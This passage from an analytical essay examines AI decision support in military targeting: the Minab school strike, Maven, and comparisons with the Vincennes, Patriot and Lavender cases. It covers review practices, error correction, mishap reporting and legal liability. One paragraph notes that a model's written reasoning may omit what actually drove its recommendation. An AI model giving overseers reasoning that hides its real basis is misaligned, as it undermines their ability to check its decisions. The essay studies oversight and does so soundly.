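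The strike might also have happened without Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Some planners in 2026 seem to have assumed that software had verified their target. Maven may have made that assumption more tempting by presenting an old record on a modern screen and leaving less time to question it, but no one has published a comparison with how the staff would have worked without it.

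CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir later made dozens of changes so that the system could reassess old intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Better flagging was therefore technically possible, but the changes do not show that its absence caused the strike.

### The unpublished inquiry

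Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike and accused the Pentagon of "damage control". An official replied that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace that stage.

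The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. This is plausible given the history of the record. But interviews with those involved could also have helped officers who were still choosing targets, and Cohen's sources said only a handful of people could see the interviews. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Lotz, the mission had asked American officials for information and received no response.

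Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Hegseth on 13 October asking him to give a publication date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the machine showed | What people believed | Check that was missing |
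|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A descending fighter | Comparing two altitude readings |
| Patriot, both shootdowns | An incoming missile | An incoming missile | Asking another unit; checking whether the system would fire by itself |
| Lavender, as +972's sources describe it | A probable militant | A militant | Examining the evidence behind the label |
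| Minab | A military site | A military site | Looking at a recent picture or a public map |

The cases do not support a general rule that people should trust machines more, or that they should trust them less. Rogers would probably have done better if he had relied on Aegis alone, but the Patriot crews relied on their system and killed three allies. An instructor who taught only the lesson of the Vincennes would have made accidents like those of the Patriot crews more likely.

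Time pressure also explains much less in some cases than in others. Rogers and those who fired on the Tornado had minutes or less, and believed they would die if they waited. An Israeli officer who approved a name in 20 seconds, if that is what happened, faced no such threat. At Minab, the Americans had years to correct the record and at least some days to review the target. Training in clear thinking under stress might have helped on the Vincennes. In the Israeli and Minab cases, the main problem was the pace that each institution had chosen.

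Minab also differs because an analyst had already reached the right answer in 2019, so a better analyst would have made no difference. Even an excellent operator in 2026 could not have read the analyst's note, which was in a separate tool, but could still have looked at a new picture. It would be unfair to judge the staff as though they had the note, but fair to ask why the age of the record did not prompt them to look.

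These mistakes can seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Investigators know which of many readings turned out to matter, and they can spend months studying what a crew saw for seconds. Witnesses and companies also have reasons to shift the blame. The Vincennes tapes partly correct for these problems because they show what the system measured, whatever anyone remembered. No comparable record is public for Lavender or Minab.

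These cases also can't show how often operators make such mistakes. Suppose one headquarters receives 100 false targets and catches 99 of them, while another receives one and misses it. Each has one disaster and one inquiry, although the first has much better reviewers working with much worse data. The public knows roughly how many targets American forces struck in the Iran campaign, but not how many proposed targets staff rejected because they turned out to be schools, or how many other strikes hit the wrong building without anyone outside Iran noticing.

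The Patriot is a partial exception, because there are counts of both its successes and its failures. American units carried out about eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so roughly one in five was a mistake. There were 41,000 sorties, so the same two mistakes also come to about one per 20,000 sorties. These figures leave out the times a crew saw a false missile on the screen, doubted it and held fire.

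## How poor decisions are detected, corrected and reported

When a Patriot crew doubts a false missile warning and holds fire, there is no crash and no inquiry. The force learns from the episode only if someone records it and the report reaches the people who can fix the fault. Armed forces have some good reporting practices, many of them from aviation, but most of the equivalents for machine-mediated messages are still proposals.

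### Before anyone acts

The easiest safeguard is to date every item. The date should be that of the observation, because a "last modified" date changes whenever a clerk corrects a spelling. Each item should also link to the original picture or report. The research on cited sources in writing tasks gives this some support. But dates only help if people act on them. Before the Minab strike, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence was old.

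A second source can catch errors in the first. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covers a July bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The aim is right, but the test is slightly off, because the second source has to be independent of the first, whether or not software produced it. People had filled in much of the target database behind the Minab strike by hand, so an officer could have checked the target against a non-AI source and still bombed the school.

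The person approving should also state grounds that somebody else could check, such as "two launchers visible in this morning's drone picture". Terms for levels of certainty need fixed meanings too, because otherwise a commander can read an analyst's "probable" as "confirmed". The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for this. The Defense Department's Inspector General (2026) found that the resulting work may not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disagreed and asked for the finding to be removed.

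Finally, someone must be able to stop the process. On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. A targeting cell could similarly let any analyst who finds a specific fault put a target on hold, and let only a named officer lift the hold, with a written reason. If analysts held 2% of 1,000 targets and each hold took 30 minutes to resolve, resolving them all would take 10 hours. This rule is untested in targeting, and it would achieve little if commanders lifted holds as readily as they bypassed the Minab warnings.

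The military already has red teams, which look for flaws in plans. The 2022 plan called for them to help prevent mistaken target identification, and the Army reopened its red team school in August 2023. CENTCOM put red-team analysts into its targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Inspector General reports that the Army has since stopped funding the school's red team instructors.

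### Signs of uncritical acceptance

While a cell is working, its supervisors can watch how people review messages. Very short reviews are a warning sign. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* calls the approvals reported from Gaza a "rubber stamp" and treats 20-second reviews as the Israeli army's normal practice, although the figure, reported by +972 Magazine, came from one officer. Twenty seconds can be enough if another analyst has already assembled the evidence and the reviewer only needs to confirm that nothing has changed. The officer's account is alarming mainly because the reviewer checked little more than whether the target was a man. Long reviews can also mislead, because the timer keeps running when the reviewer stops to answer the phone.

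Commands also have a reason to present speed as a success. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region. Much of that reduction may have come from less waiting for other offices rather than from shorter reviews. A command that measures only the total time cannot tell which of the two it has reduced.

An operator who rejects almost nothing may be approving messages without checking them, or the machine may rarely make mistakes. If 1% of messages are false, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 messages still has a 13% chance of seeing no false ones, and would then reject none. An earlier reviewer may also have removed the false messages. A rejection quota would make things worse, because operators would meet it by rejecting true messages.

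Comparing the time a reviewer spends on easy and doubtful messages is more informative than looking at their average. Two reviewers can both average 33 seconds per message even if one spends 33 seconds on everything, while the other spends 10 seconds on the nine messages in ten that are fresh and well sourced and four minutes on the tenth, which is old or rests on one source. The first reviewer may have had no way to tell which messages were doubtful, so a supervisor should check what the screen showed before blaming the reviewer. Planted errors test a reviewer's checking more directly, and a worrying pattern in review times is a good reason to use some.

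According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was very probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

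In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the speed and scale of AI-planned attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that decision support can degrade the judgement on which legal compliance depends. It added that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that many approaches to governing military AI assume that human control will be a meaningful safeguard.

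These arguments come from informed critics, and the list of witnesses included no serving officer or official. The experiments with cadets support the arguments only in part, since most cadets resisted the wrong advice. But the claim that approval *may* not ensure control is modest and hard to dispute, because a record of approval does not show that the person had the time and information to refuse.

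Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House draft of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI systems that influence decisions on the use of force, including those that recommend targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says it is uncertain whether the new rules will win final passage. Guidelines requiring commands to measure how people review messages would be more useful than a requirement for another signature.

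### How a correction should travel

Finding an error helps only if the correction reaches everything based on that error. In an invented case, a drone photographs two lorries carrying long tubes behind an agricultural college at 06:10. An image model labels them rocket launchers, and the label goes into a database. By 09:00 four items depend on it: a paragraph in the morning intelligence summary, a recommendation to strike at 11:00, a longer route for a fuel convoy, and a slide that an officer has sent to an allied headquarters. At 09:40 an analyst sees in a new picture that the lorries are drilling a well.

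| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:41 | Pause urgent actions | The analyst phones the artillery cell, which suspends the strike. |
| 09:45 | Change the source record | The analyst marks "rocket launchers" as withdrawn, enters "well-drilling lorries" and attaches the new picture. |
| 09:50 | Find everything derived from it | The software lists the four items and everyone who received them. |
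| 10:00 | Tell the recipients | Each gets the wrong claim, the right one and the item to remove. The allies also get a phone call. |
| 10:20 | Decide on pending actions | The commander cancels the strike and lets the convoy continue. |
| 11:30 | Check that it worked | A clerk searches for the old label and calls anyone who has not confirmed. |

Urgent pending actions must be held first, even though the hold nominally comes after finding and telling people, because tracing every copy might take longer than the time left before the strike. The first hold can be provisional and needs only a phone call.

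The analyst withdraws the old label but does not delete it, because an investigator may later need to know what the commander saw at 09:00, and because the correction could be wrong. The record must also be protected from the image model, which will otherwise label the same lorries as launchers again in the next picture.

Finding the derived items takes some judgement. Suppose the morning summary said that enemy artillery was building up in the district, and cited record 114 and a second report. If the second report came from a different sensor, the sentence might stay, but with less confidence. If the second report was a summary of record 114, the two sources were one and the sentence has to be removed. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting, and it is hard to spot without provenance records.

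The commander does not have to reverse every action. The convoy is already on a longer but safe road, and turning it around could cause more trouble than the detour.

The message to recipients has to include what changed, because a busy officer can't work that out from "Record 114 updated." It should also go directly to everyone who holds a copy. If each office instead passes on nine out of ten corrections to the next, a headquarters four steps away will receive only about 66% of them. The original errors probably reach it more often, because they go out with the routine reports.

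No published trial shows how well this procedure works in a military headquarters. The case for it comes mostly from failures, including the 2019 note about Minab that went unseen. A force could test the procedure cheaply by planting a correction in an exercise and counting how many headquarters still show the old label an hour later.

### Logs and after-action reviews

Investigators need to know what an operator saw, which may differ from what the database contains by the time they look. A useful log therefore saves the screen as the operator saw it, the software version, the items they opened, how long they took to decide and the reasons they gave. The USS Vincennes tapes show how valuable such a record can be.

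Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs and to keep the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. The reasoning is less trustworthy than the log because the model wrote it and may have left out whatever drove the recommendation. In their memo, they partly recognise this by suggesting that the Pentagon could require "faithful" reasoning from suppliers and make them declare any limits on how far people can interpret their systems.

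After-action review has good evidence behind it. In this method, which the US Army developed in the 1970s, those involved discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. The result covers debriefs in general, so it doesn't show how well they would work for decisions based on machine advice, where a team may never learn that a message was false. In training, an instructor who planted the error can tell the team about it, but after a real operation someone has to investigate whether the message was true.

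Knowing the outcome also distorts these discussions. A headquarters could reduce this distortion by showing the saved screen to an officer from another unit and asking for a decision before revealing what happened. It should choose some cases at random from decisions that seemed to go well, which would otherwise get no review.

### Mishap reports and Responsible AI officers

Each US military service has a safety organisation that collects reports of mishaps, meaning accidents that injure people or damage property. The services grade mishaps mainly by the severity of the injuries and the cost of the damage, which suits aircraft and vehicles. A mistranslation caught in time causes no injury or damage, so it would fit at best into the separate, less formal reporting of hazards and near misses.

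CSET proposes adapting the mishap system for AI. A Responsible AI officer in each unit would document flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, report incidents to a higher authority, and pass new information back to the unit. Recording both kinds of error is sensible because they often occur together, as they did at Minab, where the record was wrong and people failed to question it.

Under CSET's proposal, an officer whose career depends on the unit's commander may hesitate to report that the commander ignored a warning, so the higher authority should also accept reports directly from operators. Incident counts should be given relative to the number of messages. Even then, a unit with 30 reports per 10,000 messages may have worse software than a unit with three, or it may just report incidents more honestly. CSET argues by analogy with safety programmes, and I know of no trial comparing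 units with and without such an officer.

### Civilian-harm inquiries

The main American rules on harm to civilians are in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), which has sections on responding to harm and reporting it publicly. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have such a policy. The department relied on the 2022 plan, which had 133 actions under 11 objectives, to carry it out. The Inspector General found that seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete by February 2025. None was finished by the end of that September, the deadline for all of them.

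Part of the delay was administrative. The committee in charge did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and it tracked progress through self-reports that one official called incomplete and inaccurate, though the Joint Staff says it verified them. In February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports this work across the forces. The Army also proposed to abolish the instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but offices had acted as though a decision was coming. The committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025.

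The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Department of War describes this as a reduction of about two-thirds, although its own figures give more than three-quarters. The centre had been building a map layer of civilian surroundings for the Maven Smart System, which a planner looking at Minab needed. It is not publicly known whether the planners had the layer.

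The instruction was still in force in April 2026, but much of the organisation for carrying it out was gone. The Inspector General concluded that the department may not be complying with its own policy. The Joint Staff replied that the department's components still meet their legal duties, and the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

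Even a fully staffed system would miss many poor decisions, because the centre's inquiries start from harm. A strike on a wrongly labelled building that happened to be empty might never be investigated. Assessors following the centre's guidance decide whether harm was "more likely than not", a reasonable standard for learning because it requires less proof than a criminal court would.

A study the centre commissioned concluded that large wars may require assessing harm across a whole area instead of incident by incident. That could give a better estimate of total deaths when investigators cannot reach every site. But it would not identify which record was wrong, so the force would also need to trace a sample of strikes back to the original messages.

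The Minab case shows how slowly an inquiry can produce lessons. Officials quoted by 凤凰网 said some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. More than four months later, over two dozen senators were still asking for the findings and a plan to prevent a repeat, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing.

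### Reporting errors and punishing them

All these systems depend on people admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if an admission can end their career. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 errors a year, and staff who expect no punishment report 60 of them. If commanders start to punish every error, staff might take more care and make only 90, but report just 18. Punishment would prevent 10 errors but raise the number that go unreported from 40 to 72. These figures are invented, and if reporting fell less, punishment could do more good than harm.

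The best evidence comes from civil aviation. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that pilots and air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially without being punished. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, wrote in 2003 that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to immunity alone. People can only fix faults they know about, but more reports do not prove that flying became safer.

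In aviation, people can still be disciplined, but the inquiry into causes is separate from the inquiry into fault. After a serious US Air Force crash, a safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what they say in confidence to punish them. A second board, whose work can support legal action and a public report, gathers its own testimony. Both boards can use the wreckage and the flight data.

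American civil aviation has a similar arrangement for lesser incidents. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A headquarters could treat machine-mediated messages in the same way. It would protect an analyst who reports having accepted a stale entry, but not one who faked a check or hid a known error. Both inquiries could use logs after serious harm, as they do flight data. Routine figures on review times should go to instructors first. If commanders used them for discipline, reviewers would soon learn to keep each message open just long enough to appear to have checked it.

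The comparison has limits. Pilots usually share the danger of their own mistakes, whereas the people harmed by a bad strike are often foreign civilians with no part in the reporting system. Keeping the lessons confidential leaves their families without an explanation, and a possible war crime needs an investigation regardless of what anyone told a safety board.

The Minab inquiry seems to have combined the safety and legal investigations, and Cohen's sources described its interviews as closely held. A separate safety board could have sent targeting staff an account of the stale record and the bypassed warnings, with names removed, within weeks, while the legal inquiry continued.

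## Who answers for a poor machine-assisted decision

A government can break the laws of war in a strike even if no court could convict an individual for it. An inquiry therefore has to consider legal liability, moral blame and the duty to explain separately. Legal liability depends on whether someone can prove each element of a breach or an offence. Moral blame depends on what a person could reasonably have known and done, so an officer may deserve it without having committed an offence. The duty to explain applies even to people who did nothing wrong, because often only they know what they saw on the screen and why they believed it.

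### The legal tests

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it does not dispute that the rule binds all states as customary law, according to *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026).

No fixed list of checks satisfies this duty. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available and on rank, since a four-star general can order new satellite pictures of every target in a country and a lieutenant can't. The duty can therefore reach the highest levels of command, as the Human Rights Watch lawyer Kumar (2026) points out in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*. Relying on an intelligence service does not absolve the commander, according to the international law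 blog Völkerrechtsblog. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is more lenient, requiring good-faith judgement on the information available and not treating a mistake as a violation in itself.

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes a stricter test, under which the commander must have consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute applies that test only to civilian superiors. Both tests require a crime by a subordinate, so Article 28 does not make a commander liable for an analyst's honest error that was not a crime, however badly the commander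 ran the headquarters.

Most war crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge. The closest offence to a mistaken strike is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Failing to verify a target is not an offence in itself. Rona, who helped draft the International Criminal Court's detailed definitions of crimes, writes that the drafters left out failure to verify because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. Some courts have accepted less than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully", where recklessness means knowingly taking a high and unjustified risk. Kumar reports that the US military generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately", which would exclude recklessness.

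American military law also has an offence that is easier to prove, dereliction of duty. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit it if they negligently fail in a duty they knew of or should have known of. A prosecutor does not have to show that they meant to hit civilians. Just Security considers this the most realistic way to hold individuals accountable for Minab. But Article 92 covers service members, so it would not normally apply to a defence secretary or a software engineer.

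A state is responsible for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty. If their failure to check broke a rule, the state owes reparation even when everyone involved acted honestly. It must also investigate credible allegations and prosecute where appropriate, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* sets out. Enforcement is weak because few courts can hear a claim against a state that has not consented. Governments often pay without admitting fault, as the United States did for Iran Air Flight 655.

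The following table applies these tests to an officer who approves a strike on a working school:

| What the officer knew | State's duty to verify | War crime | Dereliction in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a school | Breached | Yes | Yes, but graver charges would apply |
| Saw a serious sign of a school and did not look further | Breached | Only if recklessness is enough | Probable |
| Saw no sign but skipped a feasible check | Breached | No | Possible, if the check was the officer's duty |
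| Made every feasible check and was still deceived | Probably not breached | No | No |

An honest mistake excludes intent, so it can protect the officer from a war-crimes conviction. The state may still be liable, because its liability depends on whether the officer checked everything they feasibly could.

### The legal analyses of Minab

Lawyers who have written about the Minab school strike largely agree that the United States breached its duty to verify. Rona calls this almost certain. Just Security stresses that the building was fixed and that its civilian use was visible in commercial satellite pictures. The lawyer who checked each target for legality would not have caught the error either if that review used the same outdated record.

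Just Security and Rona disagree about whether the strike also broke the ban on attacking civilian objects. Just Security thinks it did on its face, although the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as a defence. Rona doubts that it did if the attackers sincerely believed the building belonged to the naval base. This makes little difference for the state, since failing to verify the target is enough for a breach. JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* also faults Iran for putting a school beside a base. That criticism may be fair, but Iran's failure to protect its civilians would not release the attackers from their duty to verify the target.

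Rona and JusticeInfo both write that the United States had accepted responsibility, but The Yeshiva World reports that it still had not formally done so in September. A state can be liable without admitting it, though families are unlikely to get compensation until it does.

The lawyers disagree more about whether there was a war crime. In JusticeInfo's view there was none, because nobody seems to have intended to hit a school. Kumar thinks there may have been one if those responsible were reckless, and more than 100 international law experts took the same view in a letter in April. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *International law experts discuss possible violations of international law* notes that a reply published by Just Security disputes that part of the letter.

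Bo (2026) goes furthest in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, arguing that the failures were so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. This infers too much, because although the school was obvious in a recent picture, the staff may not have looked at one. Bo is right that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a particular officer was aware of the danger.

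The July reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts about the need to re-verify old intelligence make recklessness more plausible. According to The New Arab, CNN's sources said the bypass contributed directly to the strike. But the alerts seem to have been about the age of the data, and Just Security's analysis suggests that a warning about this particular building would matter much more.

The number of targets a person approves also affects how much risk they take. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for Minab, that one listed building in 1,000 is really a school or clinic. An officer who approves one strike without a check runs a 0.1% risk of hitting a school or clinic, while a commander who approves 1,000 such strikes runs a risk of about 63% of hitting at least one. The commander could therefore be reckless even if the officer is not.

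In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make a similar argument about the Israeli system Lavender. They contend that an army that accepts errors in 10% of cases accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack. If reviews caught no errors, an officer approving 50 names from such a list would have a 99.5% chance of approving at least one by mistake. The Rome Statute gives their argument some support, because under it people intend a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

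Some mistaken strike is nearly certain in any large air campaign, even when everyone is careful, so that near-certainty shouldn't be enough to make a commander a criminal. A better test is whether the commander left out checks that would have reduced the risk with little effort. The Minab commanders look worse on this test, because even a short review of recent pictures would probably have revealed the school.

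Just Security reports that the principal moved surviving pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room. Accounts differ on whether there were two missiles or three. The duty to take "constant care" of civilians continues during an attack, so an inquiry should establish whether anyone could see what the first missile had hit and stop the rest.

Rona thinks that those who set the policies are more exposed to prosecution than those who fired. Subordinates who follow orders are liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful. Rona adds that commanders could face prosecution if they should have known that their policies would lead to fatal violations. This goes further than Article 28, which requires a crime by subordinates. Rona tries to meet that requirement with American law, which makes it an offence to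 breach a 1907 rule on sparing buildings devoted to "religion, art, science, or charitable purposes". The rule does not mention schools, and an American court might well refuse to extend it to them.

The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over the strike because neither country has joined it. American practice suggests that punishment at home is unlikely too. After American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, a military investigation found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. It did not call this a war crime, because the attack was unintentional. Kumar calls the discipline that followed minimal.

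### What a competence standard changes

A competence standard would provide evidence about who should have known what, though it would not settle guilt by itself. A captain who passed a test on outdated entries in May can hardly claim in June to have been unaware that entries go out of date. If unit rules also required opening the latest picture, an investigator could show that the captain had a duty and knew of it.

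A missed error does not prove negligence, even when the operator is qualified. If the force's standard allows operators to accept 5% of false messages, an operator can meet that standard and still miss some errors. Investigators should therefore ask whether the operator made the required check, not only whether they caught the error.

A competence standard matters to commanders because, under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a person who fails through ineptitude rather than negligence or lack of effort is not guilty of dereliction. The manual's example is a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify. By the same reasoning, an untrained analyst who made an honest attempt to check a target should not be convicted, and the investigator should turn to the commander who gave the analyst the job. That commander can reply that the analyst seemed capable enough, unless a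 standard provides a test result that the commander either read or neglected to ask for.

The standard can also expose an institution that works too fast. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between situations where time is inherently short and those where superiors create the pressure. No staff rule can change the fact that a nuclear missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch, but a daily quota of approved targets is a choice. If each qualification recorded the test conditions, an investigator could see when a headquarters had exceeded them, such as by giving analysts 72 seconds per message when they had qualified with 12 minutes.

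Certificates could make it easier to blame junior operators, since a force can reply that the operator was trained. The document that sets the certification requirements should therefore also set the minimum staffing and review time that commanders must provide.

### One strike in three versions

Suppose a program translates an intercepted call and reports that fighters have stored rockets in a warehouse at a river port. The call is 16 days old. Six days ago an aid agency moved displaced families into the warehouse and sent its location to the force, which added the building to the list of protected sites. Checking that list takes two minutes. A captain approves the strike, and 11 civilians die.

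In the first version, the screen shows the date of the call, and the captain passed a test on old messages last month. She has 15 minutes and a working link to the list, but she approves after one minute without opening it. She bears most of the responsibility. A dereliction charge would be reasonable, but she did not commit a war crime, because she did not know or suspect that families were inside. Her colonel would have little to answer for unless earlier signs had shown that she skipped checks.

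In the second version, the captain arrived that morning from a transport unit and has failed the test. The colonel knows this and has a qualified officer free in the next room. The captain does search the list, but enters the coordinates in the wrong format and takes "no results" to mean that the site is unprotected. She made an honest attempt at a task she could not do, so the colonel is mainly at fault, for choosing her.

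In the third version, the captain and colonel are both qualified. Headquarters requires a decision every 60 seconds and has removed the list from the screen to save time. The colonel has objected twice in writing, and the general has refused to change anything, although no attack is imminent. The general bears most of the responsibility, along with any staff who approved the change knowing what it removed. The captain arguably still should have refused to approve anything under those conditions, but it would be harsh to blame her as much as in the first version.

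In all three versions, the force could have made a two-minute check but did not. The state therefore owes the families the same reparation and explanation in each, and the captain has to describe what she saw even when she was not at fault. If the rockets had been about to launch at a city, with one minute left to stop them, approving the strike might not have been a poor decision.

### Whether command responsibility is enough

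Some writers think the existing rules of command already cover these cases. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the person who authorises a weapon's use has always been responsible, because no weapon has ever had intentions. On this view, a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it is in the same position as one who orders artillery fire on an unverified report. The US Navy can remove a captain for a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her.

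Filler argues that AI is dangerous mainly as an excuse, calling it a "moral car wash" through which leaders come to see violence as something the system authorised. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) agrees that relying on AI does not absolve a commander. Filler adds that a commander who refuses AI that would have spared civilians is not innocent either.

I find this persuasive as an account of moral and professional responsibility, but it is incomplete as an account of the law. The Navy can relieve the sleeping captain without proving a crime, whereas command responsibility under Article 28 requires a crime by the commander's subordinates. There may be no such crime in the third version of the warehouse strike, so the general could escape liability under Article 28 completely. A government that wants commanders to answer for reckless staffing or tempo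 needs to punish those failures directly, through dereliction charges or removal from command.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is unfair to blame people for something they could neither predict nor control. If a system learns from data, its designers may not foresee what it will do, and its users may not understand why it acted as it did. The machine can't be meaningfully punished. A wrong choice could therefore cause a death for which no one deserves blame.

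The argument that there is a gap in responsibility still has force when a person makes the final decision with decision support, if that person had good reason to trust the machine. Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) points out that the legality of an attack often depends on the commander's explanation of it, and that even the designers of some neural networks cannot trace how the networks reached an output. A commander who doesn't know why the software chose a building will struggle to show that attacking it was reasonable.

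Filler replies that human judgement under stress has always been opaque too, and that a machine's logs can give investigators better evidence than a frightened officer's memory. Filler adds that a log does not make anyone accountable, because somebody still has to answer for what it records. A commander can justify a target without explaining the model by pointing to independent evidence, such as a recent drone image.

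People can also foresee a rate of error without foreseeing each error. Whoever fields a system that mislabels one building in 50 knows that it will mislabel some, and can decide how much checking that requires. Minab is poor evidence for the gap, because people could understand the outdated record and had years to correct it.

Sometimes a well-tested system will make a new kind of error, a competent operator will check its output properly, and civilians will still die. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for such deaths, as with some accidents that involve no software. Even then, the state can explain what happened and compensate the families.

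### Operators as scapegoats

The opposite worry is that someone who doesn't deserve the blame will take it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The approval form may still carry the name of an operator who can't see how the software works, has no time to check it and isn't allowed to change it. Filler similarly warns that senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge and control, so that blame moves down the chain of command.

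Incentives can make this worse. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an official who overrides a machine will be blamed personally if the override goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the machine. An analyst who expects this has a reason to accept doubtful targets. If the force punishes the analyst after a disaster, it is punishing behaviour it encouraged.

But some operators do deserve blame. The captain in the first version of the warehouse strike had the training, the time and the list, and calling her a victim of bad design would excuse her carelessness. Blaming the whole system can also protect senior people. The failures behind Minab may well have involved many layers, as an official told CNN in a report carried by KEYT, but that would not excuse the commanders who bypassed the alerts.

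Investigators could test for scapegoating with a blind review, as in after-action discussions, by having several qualified operators make the same decision under the original time limit. If most of them also approve the strike, the fault probably lies with the display, the data or the tempo. If nearly all of them stop to check, the original operator has more to explain.

### Developers and integrators

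*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators have to tell developers how the military will use the product and teach users what its output means. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators' work.

Müller and colleagues use the Battle of Midway in 1942 as an example. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base broadcast a false report that it was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame how people used the codes, including repeating one codeword for the same place, and say better integration would have taught users to vary it.

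Their article concerns decisions to go to war, but the point also applies to targeting. Someone had to decide which databases fed Maven, whether old records produced an alert, and what analysts learned about both. Bo argues that failing to configure such settings properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Bo assumes that the system could already flag old data. If it could, and planners left the function off, they and the integrators are at fault. If it could not, the developer and the officials who bought the system bear more of the responsibility. Changes made after the strike allow Maven to flag inconsistencies, which suggests that at least part of the function was missing.

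Contractors are difficult to hold liable. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court ruling, a contractor generally has a defence if it built equipment to precise specifications that the government approved and warned of any dangers that only it knew about. This defence is reasonable when an army insists on a bad design, but it would be much less so if the company knew that users expected a warning the software did not give, and said nothing.

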